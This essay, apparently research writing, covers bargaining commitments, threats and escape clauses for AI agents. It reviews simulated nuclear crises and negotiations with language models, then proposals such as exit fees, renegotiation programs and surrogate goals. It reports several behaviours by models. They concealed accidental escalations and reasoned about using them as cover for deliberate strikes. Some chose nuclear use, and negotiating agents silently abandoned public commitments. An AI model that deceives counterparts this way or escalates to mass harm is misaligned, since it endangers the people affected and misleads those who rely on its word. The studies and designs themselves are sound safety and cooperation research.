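If B always accepts, A has an incentive to demand 80. Refusing every time removes that incentive but guarantees a breakdown whenever A has committed by mistake. The middle policy, under which B still concedes most of the time, also removes the incentive and leads to fewer breakdowns.

Exactness helps here because a program can follow the die every time, and its opponent can check that it will. A person whose roll meant she should refuse would be tempted to take the 20 units anyway, and an opponent who expected this would demand 80. Such a program is neither a bully nor a coward in Kokotajlo's sense, because it sometimes turns down 20 units when the only alternative is nothing. He worries that designers may build agents without this policy, or that agents may bind themselves before they are wise enough to adopt it.

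The policy also assumes that both sides know how much they are dividing. Suppose A knows that there are 12 dollars, while B believes there are 10. A asks for 6, which is half, and B refuses about one time in six. If B took A's word for the total, A could claim there were 12 dollars when there were only 10, and ask for 6. Some honest demands will therefore fail unless A can prove how much money there is.

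A sincere disagreement about fairness has a similar effect. If A believes it deserves 6 of the 10 dollars because it did more of the work, it may apply the same policy to B and refuse some of B's demands for 5. Both policies are meant to discourage greed, but each agent now punishes the other for a request the other considers fair. Neither can settle the disagreement by pointing to its policy, because the policy already assumes what the fair share is.

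B's policy deters A only if A can predict it before choosing a demand, so it can fail when both commit simultaneously. If A has already bound itself to 80, perhaps because it expected B to give in, the policy can no longer change A's demand, and more than a third of such standoffs end in breakdown. That is still better than when both bind themselves unconditionally to 80, which makes breakdown certain.

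## How language models behave in simulated standoffs

Most AI agents today run on large language models, which choose each move as it comes and can usually change course, unlike programs that read each other's code and follow rules fixed in advance. These agents can still back down in all the ways that an exact commitment would rule out. Researchers have begun to use simulated crises and negotiations to test whether language models do back down.

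### Nuclear crises without a single concession

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted the other's next action.
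2. Each chose a signal, which declared what it was going to do, and wrote a short public statement.
3. Each chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal.
4. Both actions took effect simultaneously. Only on the next turn did each model see what the other had signaled and done.

The models chose from 30 described actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions. The smallest required only symbolic gestures of restraint, and another was to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire. No model chose any of the eight in any game. The models de-escalated only by attacking less forcefully or by returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Returning forces was the mildest action they took, and they chose it 45 times (6.9% of choices).

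Opponents seldom de-escalated after a threat. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, which begins with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, and opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. After the actual use of tactical nuclear weapons, they de-escalated 18% of the time in the main analysis and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated after 27% of those. These rates would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for turns that followed no threat, since a model might have de-escalated anyway.

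In one game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that the two sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral, then chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes. It reasoned that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." Payne suggests two explanations for the lack of concessions. Training may let models learn to escalate but not to capitulate, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

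A game could stay fairly calm without either side conceding. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute with no deadline, the game lasted the full 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling, and control of territory hardly changed.

### How the rules and briefings discouraged retreat

A third explanation is that the game gave the models almost no reason to concede. On each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had acted more forcefully, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game outright, and in games with a deadline, the side with more territory at the end won. Conceding to an opponent that was still attacking therefore lost more ground than responding weakly.

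Payne's scoring also had no real equivalent of the heavy shared loss that makes players yield in the game of chicken. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but one side still won. The closest equivalent was a rule that ended the game if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn.

The briefings also discouraged retreat. Claude's remark about rivals worldwide closely follows its scenario, in which the established power was told that backing down "triggers a cascade of challenges globally". In another scenario, allies had said they would reconsider their security commitments if the leader looked weak. In a third, the models were warned that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. The models also played assigned characters, a president concerned about appearing weak and a premier who had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. The briefings and characters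 left little room for the good reasons that lead human audiences to forgive a retreat.

Payne considers the objection that the Cold War setting steered the models, and replies that they behaved very differently in the same setting. For example, when there was no deadline, Claude won all six of its games against other models, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its own. This is a good answer for the differences between the models, but the setting could still explain the lack of concessions, because all three models shared that behavior and all their briefings used the same setting.

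GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It won six of its eight deadline games against other models. In one game, its reasoning described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but the alternative as certain defeat. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. Still, a model's restraint in open-ended games may not carry over to games with a deadline.

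Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and newer models have since replaced all three that played. The study also provides little evidence about exact commitments, because signals were not binding and no model could lock itself into an action or prove what it would do. The models therefore could not race to commit. The games tested whether models would concede when they were free to do so but the rules rewarded refusing.

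### Threats the models dropped

The models sometimes backed away from actions they had announced. Payne gave each action a hidden value between −95 and 1,000 and counted how often a model acted at least 50 points below its signal. Gemini did so on 26% of turns, GPT-5.2 on 15% and Claude on 10%. These turns count as retreats from a threat, even though the model conceded nothing to its opponent.

Opponents noticed when GPT-5.2 didn't follow through on its nuclear signals. After this happened twice in one game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's credibility was "shattered". In another game, GPT-5.2 threatened to use nuclear weapons on turn 18 but made only a conventional attack. On turn 19, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back again. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which an accident in the simulation turned into all-out nuclear war. Payne leaves open whether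 GPT-5.2 had planned the surprise.

Being believed didn't reliably help either. The two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and finished the game on turn 7. Payne calls this a credibility trap, in which each side escalates faster because it believes the other's threats. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible, and their game was quiet and lasted 40 turns. Each model played itself only once, so the difference may come from the models or from the different scenarios they played.

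### Accidents that nobody explained

The simulation also gave the models an honest excuse for some escalations. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. That model was told the change was an accident, but its opponent saw only the more severe action.

Models could explain an accidental escalation in their public statements, and were prompted to consider doing so. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to use the accidents to their advantage. GPT-5.2 reasoned that one of its accidents might have made it seem willing to escalate unpredictably, and Claude reasoned that one of its own could provide cover for a deliberate escalation.

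When an action was an accident, the models didn't say so, although governments sometimes use that excuse even for a deliberate probe. Silence may have been the better move under rules that rewarded pressure, because an opponent couldn't have checked the claim, and admitting the accident would have given up whatever fear it had caused.

Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne sees this as the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances, but assuming intent may have been reasonable. By the rates Payne reports, the models acted at least 50 points above their signals roughly 105 times in the tournament, and at most 46 of those could have been accidents. An opponent that always assumed intent would have been right more often than not. The deliberate surprises also made a truthful claim of accident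 less believable, even before any model made one.

### Single decisions

Other researchers have asked models for one decision at a time instead of running a contest. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In 76 of them, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and chose among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and the wording, and asked every question five times with the answer options in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses.

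In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. These rates aren't directly comparable with the result of Payne's tournament, where at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The benchmark counts single answers and had no score to win, while a tournament game counts if either side makes even one nuclear strike in as many as 40 turns.

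When asked the same crisis question five times, the model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. An opponent could not be sure whether such an agent would carry out a threat, even after seeing it handle an identical crisis.

The answers also depended on which state the model was advising. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Telling the model that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't treat the differences between states as errors, since some states' actual policies threaten early nuclear use.

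The benchmark can't show whether a model would concede, because the mildest answer was not to escalate. But in a small related check, Jensen and colleagues repeated some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra answer and asked what the model would recommend instead. For arms control, where the original choice was only to cooperate or not, models chose the extra answer in 14 of 24 cases and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

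Payne's list of actions had a similar gap. A model could withdraw its forces or propose a ceasefire, but it couldn't choose to withdraw only if the opponent withdrew too. It could make that offer in words, but nothing held either side to it. The models' apparent refusal to concede may partly have been an unwillingness to go first.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models, some of them newer than Payne's, on the last round of a fictional contest over resources. The model advised the only side with nuclear weapons and was told that launching them would win the game and that the other side could not retaliate. The prompt also said that the side's leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. In one version the side was losing and only a launch could save it, while in another it was already certain to win. The table shows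 how often five of the models launched, out of 30 runs for each combination.

| Model | Losing, English prompt | Losing, Japanese prompt | Winning, English prompt | Winning, Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

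This shows that some models will accept defeat, although it was not a standoff, since the opponent couldn't hurt the side with the weapons. Claude Haiku 4.5 let its side lose in 27 of 30 English runs when it could have won by launching. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same in more than half of its Japanese runs, and its reasoning in most of those used the Japanese word for defeat. Declining the most extreme action is a smaller step than offering the opponent a concession, because these models could still order a conventional attack.

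GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when it had already won. In Payne's games, the same model never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war and repeatedly lost because it held back. The threat of retaliation, the wording of the prompt and how much the model reasoned could each explain the difference. Results from one simulation are therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave in another.

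None of these experiments had people make the same decisions as the models. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same wargame, a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. These models were older than all the others described here.

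### Public commitments that agents drop without warning

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied ordinary negotiations between pairs of models that shared a limited supply of materials, such as 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each model had private projects that earned points and needed particular mixtures of materials. Each could send up to five messages before submitting its purchases without seeing the other's. If together they asked for more of any material than was available, both got nothing.

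Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games across all pairings. Of the 2,880 rounds, 15.7% ended in breakdown. The share was 24.7% when the agents' projects conflicted most and 6.9% when they didn't conflict. Talking made breakdown much less common, even though nothing held the agents to what they said. When copies of the same model played the rounds with the most conflict, 78% ended in breakdown without messages and about 30% with them.

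Yao and colleagues used other language models to label what happened in each round. One label, agreement abandonment, applies when an agent publicly says what it will take or leave, then does something materially different without first revising, retracting or renegotiating what it said. The statement must be specific enough for its partner to rely on. For example, an agent announces that it will take 4 units of silicon and no fiber, then takes 4 silicon and 6 fiber. If there are 10 units of fiber and its partner has planned to take 8, both get nothing. The partner could have settled for 4 units of fiber if the agent had announced its change of mind.

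An agent abandoned a commitment in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds that ended in breakdown. About 38% of the rounds with an abandoned commitment ended in breakdown, compared with 11% of the rest. In some cases, the agent worked out a new plan from scratch in its private reasoning and never mentioned the split it had proposed. In others, the agent noticed a more profitable option after its partner had accepted.

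Yao and colleagues suspected that the agents might know too little about each other's needs, so they showed both agents all the projects in another 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen. Breakdowns fell from 12.3% to 8.1% of rounds, but abandoned commitments hardly changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%, even though the agents now knew what their partners needed.

These agents often gave no reason or apology before acting, so their partners were hurt by a retreat they didn't know about. A binding commitment would have helped in many of these rounds because, unlike the parties to a standoff, the two agents had already found a division both could accept.

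The labels are less certain than the counts of breakdowns. On 40 rounds that people also labeled, agreement on abandoned commitments was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labeling models were also given the outcome of each round, which may have made them more likely to attribute a breakdown to a broken commitment. Yao and colleagues didn't test pairs of people, who might also forget or abandon such agreements. They say more work is needed to distinguish confusion from deliberate cheating.

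The labeling models found repair, in which an agent notices a misunderstanding and the two reach a better shared understanding, in 23.8% of all rounds but in only 0.9% of those that ended in breakdown. This is partly true by definition, because agents that had corrected a misunderstanding would rarely go on to ask for too much. Repair was also the least reliable label, with an agreement of only 0.30. The agents recovered better from one round to the next than within a round. After a breakdown they almost always changed their purchases, and they earned points in 83.3% of the following rounds. A breakdown lost them one round out of four, so they had another chance, which two parties in a serious standoff might not get.

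## Building a way out into machine commitments

The language models in these experiments could drop a commitment at any time, while a program with an exact commitment can't drop it. A designer can aim for something in between by writing an escape clause into the commitment. The clause might let an agent leave for a fee, replace the worst outcome with a milder one, hand the decision to someone else, or end the commitment on a fixed date, but an opponent who can read the clause will look for ways to exploit it.

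### What leaving should cost

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann modeled how a government could commit to a central bank's decisions but keep a way out that carries a penalty. A government that wants people to expect low inflation can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Such a banker also responds badly to economic shocks, so the government keeps the power to overrule her if it accepts the penalty. The penalty outweighs the benefit of overruling her after an ordinary shock, but not after an extreme one. The banker knows this, so she gives way when a shock is extreme.

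The exit price should therefore be more than an agent would ordinarily gain by breaking its commitment, but less than it would lose by keeping it in a disaster. As with the deposits described earlier, an exit price high enough to make A's threat believable in the game of chicken also keeps A from escaping the breakdown, so it helps only if some breakdowns are much worse than others.

Suppose A's program will fire on any ship that crosses a line. A would normally lose 10 by firing, but one time in 20 it would lose 100, for reasons that B can't see, such as a warning from one of A's allies. If A can leave the commitment by giving up 20, yielding means losing 21, including the 1 it concedes. A therefore stands firm in the normal case and yields when it would lose 100 by firing. B sees only a 5% chance that A will yield, far below the 90% B would need to stand firm, so the threat still works.

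B can exploit this exit by creating the disaster itself. If it fills the ship with refugees, firing will cost A 100, and A will pay to leave. Currency traders can do something similar to a government that has promised a fixed exchange rate and would suffer politically for devaluing. If they expect a devaluation, they sell the currency, and defending the rate may become so expensive that the government devalues, even though it might have kept the rate if they had trusted it to.

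Raising the penalty for breaking a commitment makes it harder to break but discourages agents from committing in the first place. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue that the penalty for reneging is a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments.

### Contracts that either side can leave

Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, proposed a contract that lets software agents back out of deals with each other. It sets a price for the work and a penalty for each party, and either party can leave by paying its penalty to the other. Because neither has to give a reason, the parties don't have to list every acceptable excuse in advance or check whether an excuse is true.

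For example, a seller agrees to do a job for 100. The job costs her 60 and is worth 120 to the buyer, so she gains 40 and he gains 20. She has time for only one job, and a rival customer then offers her either 105 or 150. If she backs out, the buyer gets only the penalty.

| Penalty for leaving | Rival offers 105 | Rival offers 150 | Combined gain if both offers are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
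| 0 | Leaves: seller 45, buyer 0 | Leaves: seller 90, buyer 0 | 67.5 |
| 20 | Stays: seller 40, buyer 20 | Leaves: seller 70, buyer 20 | 75 |
| 60 | Stays: seller 40, buyer 20 | Stays: seller 40, buyer 20 | 60 |

Suppose a seller agrees to do a job for 100, and the job is worth 120 to the buyer. With no penalty for leaving, the seller will leave for an extra 5, so the contract doesn't protect the buyer. A penalty of 60 makes the seller turn down an offer that could have made both of them better off. A penalty of 20 equals the profit the buyer would lose, so the seller leaves only if a rival offers more than the job is worth to the buyer.

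The calculation changes if the buyer may leave too. Suppose the rival has offered 150, the penalty is 20 for either party, and the seller has to decide before the buyer does. She thinks there is an even chance that he has found a cheaper supplier and will leave. If she leaves now, she makes 70. If she waits and he leaves, she collects his penalty, takes the rival's job and makes 110. If he stays, she has to do the original job and makes 40. Waiting makes her 75 on average, so she waits. The buyer may wait for the same reason, so both may keep a contract that each would have paid the penalty to leave.

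Sandholm and Lesser prove that these contracts can help both parties despite the waiting. In their example, a buyer expects to find another supplier at a price between 0 and 100, and a seller expects another customer to pay between 0 and 110. The averages are 50 and 55, so no fully binding price suits both. But they can agree on a price of 52.5 if the buyer can leave by paying 30 and the seller by paying 20. If the buyer were sure to stay, the seller would leave for any offer above 72.5. Because the buyer has a 22.5% chance of leaving, the seller leaves only for an offer above 87. Still, the buyer's expected cost falls from 50 to about 46, and the seller's expected income rises from 55 to about 62.

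An agent can exploit such a contract by insisting on announcing its decision last. If the other agent leaves, the last one can claim that it meant to stay, and so collect the penalty. In Sandholm and Lesser's remedy, each agent sends its decision encrypted, and sends the key only after receiving the other's message.

An agent can also avoid the penalty by staying in the contract and performing it badly. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) considers agents that can see each other's plans before they sign. They would refuse to sign with an agent whose planned breach would leave them worse off than no contract, but they might sign if the breach was smaller. If the breach also comes late, as when a buyer withholds part of the last payment after every delivery has arrived, the victim can no longer retaliate by withholding its own work. *Designing Electronic Markets for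 Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) notes that outside a closed software market, a party may also find a legal argument against paying, or an event that the penalty clause doesn't cover.

### A fee for dropping a threat

A penalty paid to the other party suits a broken promise, because it compensates someone who relied on the promise. When an agent backs down from a threat, the same payment rewards the target for standing firm. If A's exit fee of 20 went to B, B would have even more reason to fill its ship with refugees, because it would get its way and collect the fee.

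A's program could destroy the money instead. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) discusses a similar penalty in government procurement, where an agency that breaks its word to a supplier pays a fine that compensates nobody. Such a penalty wastes money that the two parties to a contract could have shared, but it is useful in a threat because A still pays for yielding while B receives none of the money.

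However, A would gain by paying the people who run the ledger to cancel the penalty. Like the house buyer's bet, the penalty makes A's position believable only if such a deal would be hard to arrange.

A firm can use debt to commit itself to aggressive production, but the firm and its lender can change the debt later if both would benefit. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) shows that such renegotiation may undermine the commitment when both know the same facts, but not generally when one knows more. It also describes debt contracts that would survive renegotiation.

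### Keeping the demands but replacing the war

An agent could avoid fees by promising to withdraw its demand if the other agent has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, points out that the other agent could exploit this promise by making a high demand. Another approach doesn't change either agent's demands, but changes what happens when they are incompatible.

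*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament lets a commission decide whether to demand it. Normally both countries would also raise an army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both commissions then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

The parliaments can instead instruct their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war.

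| The commissions' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies | How the commissions must value the result without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands conflict, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call it safe because it doesn't depend on how likely the commissions are to clash or on what a fair division would be. But they assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that the commissions play two games with the same structure in the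 same way.

Each instruction must take effect only if the other country has given the same one. Otherwise a country could disarm and then lose 5 to an armed neighbor. A country could also cheat by secretly telling its commission not to worry about a clash. The commission would then demand the desert every time, while the other commission still tried to avoid what it had to treat as a war.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for improvements that don't require anyone to inspect how the other side makes decisions. In their main example, two countries dispute a sea route, and each can claim its share with its navy or with an announcement. The countries agree to write their choices on paper, reveal them at the same time, and then carry out the result they fixed in advance for that combination of choices.

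| What the papers say | Payoffs if the countries acted on their choices | Average payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| The first sends its navy, the second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every number in the last column equals 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2, so in theory the countries have no reason to choose differently, and neither expects to do worse than under the original payoffs. If both write "navy", they toss a coin to decide between sharing the route and fighting a real war. An observer can check that they carried out the result. But a country that loses the toss would be better off breaking its word, so the agreement needs a court or a valuable reputation to back it.

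### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply the idea to programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and works as follows:

1. If the other program has no renegotiation step, carry out the default.
2. If it has one, work out what would happen if both defaults ran.
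3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs name the same replacement, carry out the replacement. It must be at least as good for both parties.
4. Otherwise, carry out the default.

An agent seems to lose nothing by adding these steps. If the other program doesn't renegotiate or names a different replacement, the agent gets the same outcome as under its default. If the replacements match, it does at least as well. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent would be willing to use such a program if it is certain the other won't punish it for doing so.

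The programs could still disagree about the replacement. Suppose two programs are dividing 100 units and each demands 80, so both would get nothing. If one names a 60–40 split as the replacement and the other names 40–60, they still get nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program's list. The programs then choose from the replacements that appear on both lists.

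Under similar assumptions about punishment, each agent would be willing to list enough replacements to guarantee both agents a minimum payoff. Each agent's minimum is the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. If 80–20 is the most unequal division available, both agents are sure of at least 20, as much as they would get by conceding, though they might have to leave the other 60 units unused. A more generous replacement, such as 50 each, would give an agent more for clashing than for conceding.

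### When a softer clash encourages bigger demands

These guarantees concern what happens after the agents have chosen their defaults. An agent that expects to lose less in a clash may choose a more aggressive default. In the 100-unit example from the second section, when commitments always held, each party committed to 80 60% of the time and expected to get 32. Suppose both now agree that if they clash, each will get 20 instead of nothing. If they still commit 60% of the time, each expects to get 39.2.

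But committing is now much safer. A party that commits gets 80 against a flexible opponent and 20 against a committed one, while a flexible party gets 50 and 20. Committing is never worse, and it is better against a flexible opponent, so both may end up committing every time. Each would then get 20, which is less than the 32 it expected before they made a clash less harmful.

An agent should therefore accept a replacement only if its opponent won't demand more as a result. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda lists several open questions about this condition:

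- **What has to stay the same?** An agent might demand 60% whether or not its opponent agrees to renegotiate, but have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the opponent would refuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't settled whether that should count as bargaining harder.
- **Can the other side check?** An agent has to show what it would have demanded if its opponent hadn't agreed to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can verify this exactly.
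- **What if one agent commits first?** The published results assume that both commit independently. An agent that can announce its commitment early may influence what the other chooses.
- **Will agents that refuse to renegotiate punish those that agree?** An opponent might use a crude rule, such as bargaining harder against anyone whose program includes a renegotiation step.

The Center has also found a way to exploit the more flexible program that DiGiovanni and colleagues propose. The program offers the minimum to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, even an aggressive one, so the opponent has little to lose by demanding more. Making the offer only to opponents that show restraint appears to fix this, but the Center hasn't confirmed it formally.

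The agenda also covers surrogate goals, which protect an agent from threats by giving people something harmless to threaten. A company could design its AI agent to care about keeping a worthless digital token, and to give in to threats against the token as often as it would to threats against the company's factory. An extortionist would gain as much by threatening the token, and if the agent refused, the factory would survive. But if he doubted that the agent cared about the token, he would threaten the factory instead. He might also demand more if he thought the company had become less careful because its factory was safe.

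### Software mediators and contracts

Unlike the human mediators described earlier, a software mediator makes the decision for an agent that uses it. It publishes its rule in advance, then acts for any agent that delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating would then never leave an agent worse off than defecting.

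In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested mediators with six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They also tested contracts under which agents pay each other depending on what they do. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If a contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2, each player ends up with 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

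Without an arrangement to support cooperation, such as a contract, a mediator or repeated play, all the models defected throughout. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models, while repeating the game worked much less well when the models kept changing partners. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so their cooperation probably depends on the incentives staying in place.

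None of the four games was a standoff, where a mediator would have a harder job. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can protect a lone delegator by defecting, which also punishes the agent that didn't delegate. In the game of chicken, a mediator that stands firm for a lone delegator risks a breakdown and a loss of 10. If the mediator yields, an opponent can exploit this by refusing to delegate and standing firm, which gets the opponent 1 instead of the 0 from a compromise. An agent that helps write the mediator's rule could also slip in terms that favor itself.

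Agents also have to understand the terms they agree to. In *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), simple contracts raised the total rewards of GPT-4 agents by about a third in an apple-harvesting game. The agents played worse when they could also choose their contract partners and the contract's length. Newer models may cope better, but an exit price or an expiry date is another term that an agent can get wrong.

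### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long a mistaken commitment can do harm, and the agent doesn't have to admit anything when the commitment lapses. A short-lived promise can still keep most of its value. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model a central bank that makes the best plan it can but has a constant chance of abandoning it. In their main example, a commitment expected to last a year and a half achieves about three quarters of the benefit of a permanent one.

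If a threat has an expiry date, its target can wait until then. Suppose A blockades B's port and commits to continuing for a fixed number of days, then settling for a compromise worth 0 to each. B would lose 1 by yielding and 0.02 for each day of the blockade, so it will wait unless the commitment lasts more than 50 days. A could keep the end date secret, but then B would have to take A's word that the commitment was long enough, which an exact commitment was supposed to make unnecessary.

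An expiry date also doesn't help if the damage is immediate. A program committed for one week to firing on a ship as soon as it crosses a line can sink the ship on the first day.

### Letting a human overrule the program

A human who can overrule the program can respond to reasons that its designers didn't foresee, but it is hard to decide who should have this power. The recipient of a promise can safely hold it, because she will release the other party only when she wants to, whereas the target of a threat would always use it to cancel the threat. If A's own government can use it freely, the program adds little to the threat.

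Penalizing the government for using an override would restore some of the commitment's credibility, as in Lohmann's model. Requiring several officials to agree would also make the override harder to use under pressure. But those officials would need enough time and independent information, which the operators of the missile defense system in Iraq lacked.

An opponent can also attack the connection between the officials and the program. If the program carries out its threat when it loses contact, a broken cable could start a war nobody wants. If it holds back, the opponent can disable the threat by cutting the cable.

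A rule that requires human approval can block a safer policy. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without permission. If a war has killed everyone who could give permission, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal that might prevent further destruction. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, though a badly designed AI might misuse it.

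### Reporting accidents

An agent also needs a way to say that it didn't mean to do something. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If one country's AI agent breaks into the other's computers by mistake, the first country's government could use a channel like this to explain before the other retaliates.

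The explanation won't help if an automatic response has already begun. A program that retaliates against intrusions would need a rule to wait, perhaps six hours, for a report and read it before retaliating. An attacker who knew the rule could count on six hours without retaliation. The program could use the time to shut out the intruder and repair the damage, which would make the delay less valuable to the attacker.

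An attacker could also report a deliberate intrusion as an accident, as governments have long done when they probe each other's borders. Suppose half of all intrusions are accidents. If attackers always claim an accident too, an intrusion reported as an accident still has only a 50% chance of being one. If each report must include the agent's activity logs, and checking them exposes four out of five false claims without ever discrediting a true one, the chance rises to 83% for reports that pass the check.

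Designers may have to make systems report accidental escalations automatically, since no model in Payne's simulated crises told its opponent that an escalation was an accident. A government may be reluctant to allow this, because an opponent could use the logs that prove an accident to learn how to cause another one.
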